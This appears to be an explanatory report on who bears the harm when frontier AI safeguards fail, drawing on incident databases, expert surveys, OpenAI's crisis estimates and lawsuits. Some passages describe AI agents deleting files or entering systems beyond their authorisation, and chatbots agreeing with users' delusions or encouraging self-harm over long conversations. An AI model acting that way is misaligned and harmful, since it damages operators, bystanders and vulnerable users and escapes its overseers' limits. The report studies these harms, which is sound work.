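# Who bears the residual risk when frontier AI safeguards fail

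## What is residual risk, and who can end up carrying it?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Engineers use the term for dams and aircraft, and it applies in the same way to frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the products built on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models that qualify change quickly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples when defining the term, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

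The safeguards developers put around frontier AI models sometimes fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, developers "still cannot fully prevent" their systems from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as giving a user instructions for a crime. The resulting harm may fall on the user or on someone who has never used a chatbot.

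### Safeguards and their failures

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system causing harm. Some safeguards shape the model during development. Others monitor or restrict the system in use, or help outsiders recognise AI-generated content. The table lists the main kinds, with limits that Bengio and colleagues describe.

| Safeguard | What it does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Removes dangerous material before training | Expensive on huge datasets; sorting errors |
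| Refusal training | Trains the model to turn down harmful requests | Attackers keep finding new ways around it |
| Content filters | Screen requests and answers | Need extra computing power; vulnerable to some attacks |
| Account monitoring | Looks for signs of malicious use, so that the developer can cut off the user | Some misuse is hard to detect; enforcement can hinder legitimate safety research |
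| Human oversight | Lets a person check or override the system's decisions | People trust automated systems too readily and work more slowly than they do |
| Isolation ("sandboxing") | Keeps an AI system from acting directly on the outside world | Also limits the useful work the system can do |
| Watermarks | Mark text, images or video as AI-made | Others can forge or remove them |

Developers can stack these measures, which is called defence-in-depth. For example, they might train a model to refuse harmful requests and also filter both the requests and the answers, so that a harmful request has to get past all three safeguards. Stacking helps more when the layers fail for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance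 of losing all three would be one in a billion, but a single fire could destroy them together, or someone could make the same maintenance mistake on each valve.

A safeguard failure is a harmful use, output or action that a safeguard was meant to stop but did not, or that a reasonable safeguard would have covered. Without the clause about reasonable safeguards, a developer could escape the definition by having no safeguards. Similarly, car makers must account for failures that arise from "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle, even where a contract prohibits that abuse, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

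Failures take three broad forms:

- **A user gets harmful help.** A fraudster has the system write convincing messages, or someone has it make a sexual image of a classmate. The victim is usually a person other than the user.
- **The system errs, or harms its own user.** It gives a wrong medicine dose with full confidence, or encourages a person in crisis to do something dangerous.
- **An AI agent acts outside its limits.** An agent is a system that uses tools and carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight. It might delete files it had no business touching, or enter a computer system that its operator never meant it to reach. The damage can fall on the operator or on an outside organisation.

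These categories sometimes overlap. A person in crisis who asks for dangerous information and receives it both misuses the system and suffers the harm. Bengio and colleagues class harmful help as malicious use, and both the errors and the straying agent as malfunctions. Their separate category of systemic risks includes the effects of AI on jobs.

Job losses caused by AI that works as intended are not safeguard failures. If an agency lays off its translators because the software translates well, a better filter would not have saved their jobs. Losing a job may hurt some households more than anything a faulty chatbot could do to them, but it calls for other remedies, such as retraining and unemployment insurance. The definition does cover workers whom a malfunctioning system injures or wrongly dismisses.

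### What remains, and who accepts it

The usual definition of residual risk comes from ISO Guide 73: "risk remaining after risk treatment". The same wording appears on lmodel's *Class* page on the term, an online rendering of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the page, documenting residual risks helps the provider think about the risks of deployment and informs end users about possible harm. But harm can reach beyond end users. NIST lists individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet, and a notice to customers does little for others who may be harmed.

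Risk analysts commonly measure risk by multiplying the probability of a bad event by its severity. If severity means the number of deaths, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 2,000 people is a risk of two expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this use of "risk" to an influential 1975 reactor safety study and describes it as standard in many disciplines today. The measure is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't show who bears the risk. Two expected deaths among a plant's operators count the same as two among the villagers downwind.

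Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and for frontier AI that is primarily the company. Koessler and colleagues write that when companies decide whether to train or release a model, they "necessarily accept some level of risk". They give the example of a company accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. The people killed in such an attack would be members of the public. Koessler and colleagues distinguish this kind of risk from risks to the business, such as lawsuits or a damaged reputation, and a company can be careful about one while taking chances with the other. The European Union's AI Act, which they quote, requires that the residual risk of systems in its "high-risk" category "is judged to be acceptable", but the quoted phrase does not specify who makes that judgment.

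### Exposure, harm and cost

Saying that someone "bears" a risk can mean that they are exposed to it, that they suffer the harm, or that they are still out of pocket after all compensation has been paid. Someone who bears a risk in one of these senses often doesn't bear it in the others.

Suppose an AI agent working for a software supplier wipes a hospital's appointment records. Every patient with a booking was exposed to that risk, most without knowing the supplier existed, but the harm falls on the smaller number whose treatment is delayed. The hospital pays for overtime and claims on its insurance. The insurer pursues the supplier and perhaps recovers half, and the next year premiums rise for other hospitals that had no part in the incident. The financial loss can be spread this way, but a patient whose tumour grew during the delay still bears the physical harm.

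The distinction between exposure and harm also affects what counts as an improvement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay separates hazards, the probability of future harm, from harms, which are "realized negative impacts". It argues that companies can each reduce the hazard in their own component without reducing the harm, because harm arises from how the components interact. Its comparison is Hurricane Katrina, after which engineers responded to the levee break by building a $14.5 billion flood control system, although depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. By the same reasoning, a lower score on a test of dangerous outputs is evidence about exposure, and only indirect evidence about how many people suffer.

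Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers currently "only internalise some" of the potential cost of the risks. Economists call the rest an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than those who decide on an activity or buy its product.

### Who decides, who benefits, who is exposed

In 2007 the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson proposed a three-party model for sorting positions like these. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) explains the model and applies it to a new type of power plant. The three roles are the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the risk-exposed, and one person can hold any combination of them.

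Seven questions go with the roles. Four are about the exposed people: how much they benefit from the exposure, how far they decide on it themselves, whether they have access to all the relevant information, and whether some of them cannot be informed or included at all. The fifth is whether the decision-maker gains from other people's exposure. The last two are whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair, and whether redistribution or compensation could make it less unfair. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) later turned the model into a procedure. The analyst assigns the roles, looks for ethically problematic combinations of them, and only then weighs up the case.

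| Case | Decides | Benefits | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver alone on an empty road | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| A factory's neighbour | The owner, and the authority that licensed the site | The owner, staff and customers; perhaps the neighbour | The neighbour, and the staff |
| A person in a faked image | The user who makes it; the developer that released the tool | That user, and the developer through its sales | The person in the image |

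The driver holds all three roles until a pedestrian is also exposed to the risk. The factory's neighbour is harder to place, because they may work at the factory or may have voted for the council that approved it. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand likewise point out that a local community in a democracy can take part in choosing its own power plant. A neighbour who was there before the factory, lost the vote and works elsewhere has little besides the exposure.

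The person in the faked image bears a risk but gains nothing from the picture and had no say in the user's request or the tool's release. Warning this person in advance is close to impossible, since nobody knows whose photograph it will be until the user picks one. The user chose to make the image, and the developer chose to release the tool and earns money from a product whose risks fall partly on others. The person may, however, use the same product every day at work, and so benefit from the technology while gaining nothing from the event. Whether that makes the exposure any fairer depends on one's moral theory, as Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand say of the model generally.

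The model puts everyone at risk into a single role. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex technologies, divided victims into operators, users, innocent bystanders and future generations. According to the passage quoted by Hess (2024) in *Empathy's Role in Engineering Ethics*, the number of people generally rises steeply from the first group to the last, while compensation for the risky activity shrinks and the risks become less well known. This pattern fits a dam, which a few people run and many more live below, better than it fits chatbots, whose users are themselves an enormous group. At least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. The same person can also be a user in one event and a bystander in another, so both terms have to refer to a particular event. The user is the person operating the AI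 system in the event that causes the harm, and a bystander is someone harmed by a system they were not using.

### The arithmetic of residual harm

A small calculation shows how a safeguard that nearly always works can still leave many people hurt. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose that users send an AI system 100 million requests a week and that 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful requests. Safeguards stop 99% of them, so 10 succeed. If each success harms 50 people who were not using the system, the week's total is 500 people, and none of them is a customer. In symbols:

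people harmed = N × p × (1 − s) × k

where N is the number of requests, p the share that is harmful, s the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop, and k the number of people each success harms. The result is one victim for every 200,000 requests, which the company could truthfully call rare. It is also 26,000 victims a year.

The next table keeps p and k fixed and changes the other two.

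| Requests per week | 98% stopped | 99% stopped | 99.9% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1,000 harmed | 500 harmed | 50 harmed |
| 200 million | 2,000 harmed | 1,000 harmed | 100 harmed |
| 1 billion | 10,000 harmed | 5,000 harmed | 500 harmed |

Raising the stopping rate from 98% to 99% halves the number of victims, because the share that gets through drops from 2% to 1%. Growth in traffic can cancel this kind of gain. If a company raises its stopping rate from 99% to 99.9% while its traffic grows tenfold, there are still 500 victims a week among people outside its customer base, because the safeguards let through a tenth of the previous share of ten times as many requests.

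The stopping rate is also the figure most likely to be overstated. Suppose the 99% comes from two filters that each catch 90% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, 100 of 1,000 requests get past the first filter and 10 get past both. If both filters miss exactly the same requests, the second filter stops none of the 100 that got past the first, and there are 5,000 victims.

The average of 50 victims per success also hides how the harm is distributed. It could describe ten frauds with 50 victims each, or nine attempts that hurt nobody and one intrusion that hurts 500. The expected total is the same, but an insurer would see two very different risks.

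Some of the 500 victims might have been harmed even without the model, because some of the ten users could have caused the same harm with a search engine or an older model. If six of them would have done so, the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to what people could already do, is four successes and 200 victims. Withholding the model would not have spared the other 300.

The same formula applies to malfunctions if p is the rate of dangerous errors. When an error hurts only the person typing, k is 1 and every victim is a user. The formula gives the same number whether a product injures 500 users or 500 bystanders.

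Real values for these quantities are hard to find. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, and wide differences in how much developers disclose about their safeguards. Systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are is also scarce for most risks, so outsiders have to count the incidents that someone happened to notice and report.

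## What do incident databases show about who is harmed?

Several organisations collect news reports of harm involving AI, and researchers have sorted those reports by victim. In one large study, 39% of incidents harmed members of the public, 35% harmed users and 34% harmed vulnerable people, with some incidents counted in more than one group. The percentages describe what journalists covered and editors recorded, which may differ a lot from what happened. Many of the incidents involve driver assistance, face recognition or social media feeds, and have little to do with frontier AI.

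### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) was inspired by aviation, where specialist investigators publish accident reports so that the industry can avoid repeating mistakes. The AIID has no investigators and relies on members of the public to submit news articles through a web form. Editors review the articles and group those about the same event under one incident number. An alleged harm or a near miss is enough for an entry (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). Atherton, one of the editors, counted 148 additions between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous quarter, which brought the incident numbers up to 1,618 (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

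The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also relies on public submissions and news reports. It includes controversies as well as incidents, so an entry may involve no confirmed harm. Richards and colleagues put its size in the hundreds of incidents in 2025. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which describes the repository as the largest crowdsourced collection of AI incidents, analysed 202 of its privacy and ethics cases. Some of these had drawn only public criticism or a government investigation.

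The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, automates the whole job. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events, and passes on the events that involve AI.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
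3. The models then classify each article about the event separately, and the most common label wins.
4. Another model reads three of the articles and writes a title, a summary and labels, including one for "affected stakeholders".
5. Software compares the new entry with existing ones, so that a model can merge duplicates.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from 17,629 on the OECD page in mid-September. The December total is about twelve times the AIID's, but the two databases count different things. Of 17 OECD entries dated 1 December 2026, six are hazards, including a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could crash asset prices and a plan to launch a data centre into orbit.

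The stakeholder labels are hard to use as a count of victims. Twelve of the 17 entries are labeled "general public", including the asset-price warning, which had harmed nobody. An entry about faked photographs of two South Korean actors together is labeled "workers" and "women". One breach of Canadian government networks appears in two entries. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports, and a model generates the labels.

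The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its cases from the AIID, 1,600 incidents by late 2026, and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of risk, severity and risk level under the EU's AI Act. According to the Initiative, about half of the incidents were intentional, and the largest category is malicious use, most of it fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. These usually harm someone other than the person using the AI system, so many of the victims were probably not operating it. Because the tracker and the AIID rely on the same reports, the tracker's figures are not independent confirmation of the AIID's findings.

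### Who appears in the records

Richards and colleagues downloaded the AIID on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. Two of the researchers read each incident's description and list of harmed parties, then assigned the incident to one or more of eight groups.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| User | People harmed as direct users of AI software or hardware | A driver using Tesla's Autopilot |
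| Participant | People who encounter AI because they are doing something else | Job applicants; customers in a shop |
| Public | People harmed in ordinary civic life that they cannot opt out of | Pedestrians; hospital visitors; scam victims |
| Vulnerable individual | People harmed because of a protected characteristic, which here includes poverty | Older people whom scammers target |
| Prominent | People harmed because they are well known | A celebrity whom someone impersonates in a deepfake |
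| Employee | People harmed while doing their jobs | An injured worker |
| Organisation | Organisations that suffer significant harm | A company that loses money or reputation |
| Nature | Explicit harm to wildlife or the environment | Rhinos harmed by poachers whom AI monitoring missed |

The groups overlap, so the shares for the public, users and vulnerable individuals add up to 108%, even without the other five groups. A pupil harmed at school counts as vulnerable, because they are a child, and as a member of the public, because children have to attend school. The Russian company Yandex released a chatbot whose racist and violent replies could harm users of every background, as well as minorities who never used it.

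If 35% of incidents harmed users, the other 65% harmed no one as a user. This is probably the study's most useful figure on who bears residual risk, but it is rough, because an employee who operates an AI tool at work might be counted as a "user" or an "employee", and some of the 65% harmed only an organisation. The 39% for the public leaves out some bystanders, such as celebrities in faked advertisements and job applicants rejected by software, who belong to other groups. It also includes scam victims, who only loosely fit the idea of people harmed by an activity they cannot avoid.

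The share of incidents that harmed users depends heavily on a few large companies. In almost 45% of incidents, one organisation both built and ran the system, and in 68% of those it was one of 16 large technology companies. When one of these companies did both, 76% of incidents harmed users. Forty-one incidents in this group were Tesla crashes, and many others involved how social media companies choose what to show people. A similar count restricted to chatbots could give very different results.

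### Severity

Incident databases count each incident once, whether it mildly embarrassed one person or killed several. Two projects try to correct for this by rating severity.

In *AI Harmonics* (2025), Vei, Giudici and colleagues analysed cases from the AIAAIC repository. They argue that most risk assessments take the company's viewpoint and neglect the people affected, so they use human annotators' judgments of harm instead. Exact severity scores are often arbitrary, so their method needs only a ranking from less to more severe. For each type of harm, they calculate a variant of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure whether cases cluster at a few neighbouring severity levels or spread across the scale. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the ranking of harm types by concentration stayed stable when they changed the severity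 ordering or added errors to the annotations.

They conclude that these two kinds of harm need the most urgent attention. The Gini-type score measures how severity is distributed within a type of harm, so a highly concentrated harm can still be rare. Richards and colleagues instead report the share of incidents that affect a given group of people, and neither measure counts victims.

The MIT tracker rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* notes that the scale applies to single incidents, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

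People also disagree about severity. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same 10 incidents in 10 categories of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that penalises large disagreements more heavily and on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That is a low standard for severity, because the experts agreed so little, and 10 incidents is a small sample.

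### Who gets an answer

Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tried to record official responses, meaning public statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledges an incident. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports tagged this way, covering 48 incidents, but only five met the definition. (They give the total as 64 in one place, but five of 163 fits their statement that 97% fell short.) Most of the others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Some quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame a supplier or customer. The five that met the definition promised to learn from the incident but didn't explain what the company had learned or would change.

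The records show little sign that victims do better when they know which company to approach. Incidents in which one organisation built and ran the system make up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Those with no known developer or deployer make up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with a response. Four-fifths of these cases involve deepfakes, and since there was no known company to respond, the tagged reports describe families, schools and lawmakers demanding action. Richards and colleagues suggest that the lack of anyone to hold responsible helped provoke these campaigns.

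Organisations tended to receive fuller responses than individual users did. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests largely on two Microsoft incidents. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist and antisemitic messages within a day of launch. When another incident harmed an organisation, Microsoft began an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues suggest the difference is due to power, since a company may find it harder to ignore another organisation than a scattered group of users. This is plausible, but two cases are too few to tell whether the victim's identity or some other difference between the incidents explains the responses.

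Regulation may matter more. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, users were harmed by a company that had built and deployed its own system. Legislators held the company to account in three of these, including under existing trading and data laws. Most of the other four responses were minor, such as temporarily switching off a feature. Richards and colleagues found no responses to incidents where another business had deployed a large company's language model.

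### Why the counts are not rates

The incident totals lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate, such as the number of conversations, car journeys or people exposed. The OECD does measure incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news events, and says this share has fallen even though incidents and hazards seem to be getting more attention. But the share could fall just because journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits.

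The numerator is selective too, because an event reaches the AIID only if a journalist covers it, someone submits the article and an editor accepts it. This can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in one year chatbots give harmful medical advice to 2,000 users and fraudsters use AI to cheat 1,000 bystanders. Few people who follow bad medical advice talk to a reporter, so 1% of those cases enter the database, compared with 4% of the frauds. The database then contains 20 harmed users and 40 harmed bystanders, which makes it look as if twice as many bystanders as users were harmed, when the true number was half as many.

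Nobody knows what percentage of incidents is actually reported, or whether reporting favours users or bystanders overall. Richards and colleagues point out that the press prefers surprising and controversial events, and that the reports in the AIID are almost all in English. *Event Registry data*, an OECD page on its monitor's earlier method, also describes the 150,000 articles processed each day as English-language. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper that sorts reports into 14 themes, finds that some themes gain coverage over time while others lose it. A theme can lose coverage because the harm has stopped, or because it has become too familiar to be news.

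The same caution applies to the growth in reports. Booth (2026) writes in the *TIME* article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reports to the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and called the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

The AIID's contents also reflect its editors' choices. A handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most prolific are current or former editors. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and noted that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports on police use of AI.

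The 2026 entries from Kosovo are a clearer case because Atherton has described how they entered the database. After reports of AI-generated media around the country's election, Atherton looked closely at local coverage and then worked backwards through older stories that had received little or no attention abroad. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, and 14 of those are among the 25 entries grouped as political influence operations.

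Political influence makes up 25 of 148 incidents (17%) with the Kosovo entries included and 11 of 133 (8%) without them, so one editor's search doubled the category's apparent share. The search also improved the database, since these incidents happened and most readers outside Kosovo would never have heard of them. Presumably many other countries have a similar backlog that nobody has searched for.

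### How many entries concern frontier AI?

Incident databases include cases that reveal little about the safeguards on systems like ChatGPT or Claude, such as a Tesla hitting a parked fire engine or a wrongful arrest after a false face match. To learn who bears the residual risk of frontier AI, researchers would have to separate out the relevant entries, but the source material often makes this impossible. Booth reports that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and news stories about faked videos rarely identify the software used. Some of that software, such as apps made for undressing people in photographs, has no safeguards.

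The quarterly batch of 148 incidents allows a rough estimate. The table uses Atherton's ten groups. An incident counts as naming a frontier system if its title mentions Claude, Gemini, Grok or an OpenAI model such as ChatGPT. Incidents in the groups for physical machines, public-sector decisions and economic harms count as other technology unless the title names a frontier system. All remaining incidents are in the last column.

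| Group | Incidents | Title names a frontier system | Other technology | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 | 3 | 0 | 22 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Sexual images | 12 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
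| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Public-sector and other institutional decisions | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Pricing, hiring and other economic harms | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **148** | **22** | **30** | **96** |

Of the 148 incidents, 22 (15%) name a frontier system. If every incident in the last column also involved one, the total would be 118 (80%). The true share lies somewhere in that wide range, unless the titles are misleading. Both limits are slightly uncertain, because a few titles name products that may run on a frontier model, such as Microsoft's Copilot, and the "other technology" column includes a military targeting system and AI-assisted layoffs, either of which could involve a language model.

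Incidents that name a frontier system are also not necessarily safeguard failures. In one of the 22, engineers allegedly fed students' personal data into Gemini, and it is hard to see which of the model's safeguards should have stopped them.

The titles also give some idea of who was harmed. Ten of the 22 describe reported or alleged harm to people or organisations that were not using the system, including victims of violence, women stalked by a user, and a company whose servers an AI system broke into. Three concern a user's suicide, suicide attempt or medical emergency. The other nine are harder to classify, either because the harm is diffuse, as when a chatbot wrongly labels a genuine war photograph, or because the title does not identify a victim.

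The ten-to-three majority for bystanders is a weak basis for any general claim about who is harmed. Journalists report on violent crime and then learn from the police or a lawsuit that the suspect had used a chatbot. A user who quietly follows bad advice leaves no such record. Atherton also warns that the batch contains a concentration of previously reported chatbot harms because the editors were working through older stories. In several of the titles, the connection between the chatbot and the crime is only alleged.

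### What experts expect

Expert surveys avoid some of the problems with news reports, though their results are opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

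The survey covered 24 risks, from fraud and loss of privacy to weapons development and the centralisation of power. Participants rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5, but only for risks on which they claimed expertise. Vulnerability meant how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI, and how badly a failure would hurt them. Responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act, and a causal role in the harm.

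Users and "affected stakeholders" were rated the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders are members of the public, consumers, and employees subject to AI decisions, whether or not they use AI themselves. Developers typically scored 3 or 4, because lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity can hurt them. Companies that supply computing power and data scored 2 for most risks. The order was nearly reversed for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. Affected stakeholders mostly scored 2 or 3.

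The panel agreed most often on the highest vulnerability ratings. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings and only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

In dangerous industries, the people at risk are normally not the ones responsible for preventing harm. Airline passengers, for example, bear the risk of a crash that manufacturers and regulators have a duty to prevent. Saeri and colleagues argue that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability lead those responsible in such industries to protect the people at risk, and that the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

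The study has several limits as evidence of who will be harmed:

- It hardly separates users from bystanders, since both groups sit at the top of the vulnerability scale and one person can belong to both.
- Some of the 24 risks, such as unemployment and environmental damage, can arise when every safeguard works.
- The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may worry more than other experts do. They also note that 79% came from Europe or North America.
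- Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so some medians rest on a small part of the panel.
- More data would not settle the disagreements about responsibility, which Saeri and colleagues describe as largely about values. Whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers build is partly a moral question.

The survey is not fully independent of the databases, either. Its authors, many of whom also took part as experts, include Sean McGregor, who started the AIID, and Simon Mylius, who helped create the MIT tracker. Other panel members have probably read the same news stories that fill the databases, so the agreement between the two sources is weaker support than it appears.

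## When do the harms fall on users?

Users bear the harm when a chatbot encourages a suicidal person, agrees with a delusion, gives dangerous advice that someone follows, or shows a child sexual or violent material. Most of the public detail comes from lawsuits, which give one side's account of conversations that few outsiders have read in full. OpenAI has also estimated that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of crisis each week, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed.

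### What users and their families allege

Many of the best-known lawsuits concern suicide. Victims and their families brought seven cases against OpenAI in November 2025 alone, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025). Batt and Dinçer work for the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs in such cases. The incidents Atherton added to the AI Incident Database that winter include an allegation that ChatGPT encouraged a 23-year-old Texan's suicide "during extended conversations".

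Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that it encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide, as Carroll (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*.

Some lawsuits allege that ChatGPT's medical advice harmed users. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A pastor says that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

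Children can also come across material that adults would choose to avoid. Atherton lists a report that chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented or celebrity characters, exposed an 11-year-old to sexual, violent and self-harm content.

The cause of harm is easier to establish in some of these cases than in others. A doctor can judge whether a medication schedule was dangerous by comparing it with standard practice. But a suicide after months of conversation usually has several possible causes, and the chatbot may have made things worse, made no difference, or delayed the death.

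### Why protection can weaken over a long conversation

A chatbot produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far. After several hundred messages, that text is mostly the user's fears and beliefs, along with the chatbot's earlier replies. If the chatbot has agreed fifty times that the neighbours are spying on the user, agreeing again is the most consistent way to continue. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a plan that develops gradually. In a very long conversation, the chatbot may also lose access to an early mention of suicide, because it can process only a limited amount of text.

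Longer conversations carry more risk even if the model never gets worse. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such reply in n replies is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2% over 20 replies and 86% over 2,000. The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a test made up of short exchanges can understate the risk to people who use a product for hours every day.

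OpenAI treats long conversations as a known weak point. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new test built from realistic long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI's latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on this test. The company also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and began moving some sensitive conversations to safer models.

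The people who have these very long conversations are not a random sample of users. A lonely person who returns every night has much more opportunity to become dependent on the chatbot than someone who asks for a recipe and leaves, and may have nobody else to tell them that the chatbot is wrong. A product can therefore be harmless for nearly everyone and still do severe damage to a few.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test general-purpose systems against an imagined typical adult, although such adults are a minority of the population. They propose five factors that affect how badly a system's behaviour hurts someone:

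- how well the person understands what the system is and what its limits and incentives are
- how easily the person can stop using it
- whether the person is still learning a skill that the system performs for them
- how much is at stake in the decisions the person makes with it
- how likely the system is to replace human company

Teenagers find it harder to stop using a chatbot because their sensitivity to reward peaks before their self-control matures, and they are more likely to substitute it for friends. Williams and Scurrell find four of the five factors elevated in people over 65, more than in any other age group, although the best-known lawsuits involve young people. Their scheme combines developmental psychology with reported incidents, and they have not measured how often each age group is harmed.

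### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI published its estimates on 27 October 2025. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, which converted two of the shares into numbers of people. The table adds the third and scores from OpenAI's automated tests of difficult conversations.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Acceptable replies, August 2025 GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, October 2025 GPT-5 |
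|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The rows add up to 2.96 million people, but some users appear in more than one, so the true total is between 1.2 million and 2.96 million. These numbers cover a single week. The annual total for people showing signs of suicidal planning could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week.

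Detection errors matter a great deal when the condition is this rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 800,000 users are planning suicide in a given week and the software detects 80% of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 560,000 people, the total is again 1.2 million, but nearly half of those flagged are errors and the software has missed 160,000 people in danger.

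These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any crisis. Many of these people were probably unwell before they opened the app, and some opened it because they were unwell. In a group of more than a million people who are considering suicide, some will die whatever a chatbot writes. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who didn't use it, or track users' outcomes before and after a change in the model. The low percentages do not show that the company is blameless either, because a harm that is rare among all users can still be common among those at risk.

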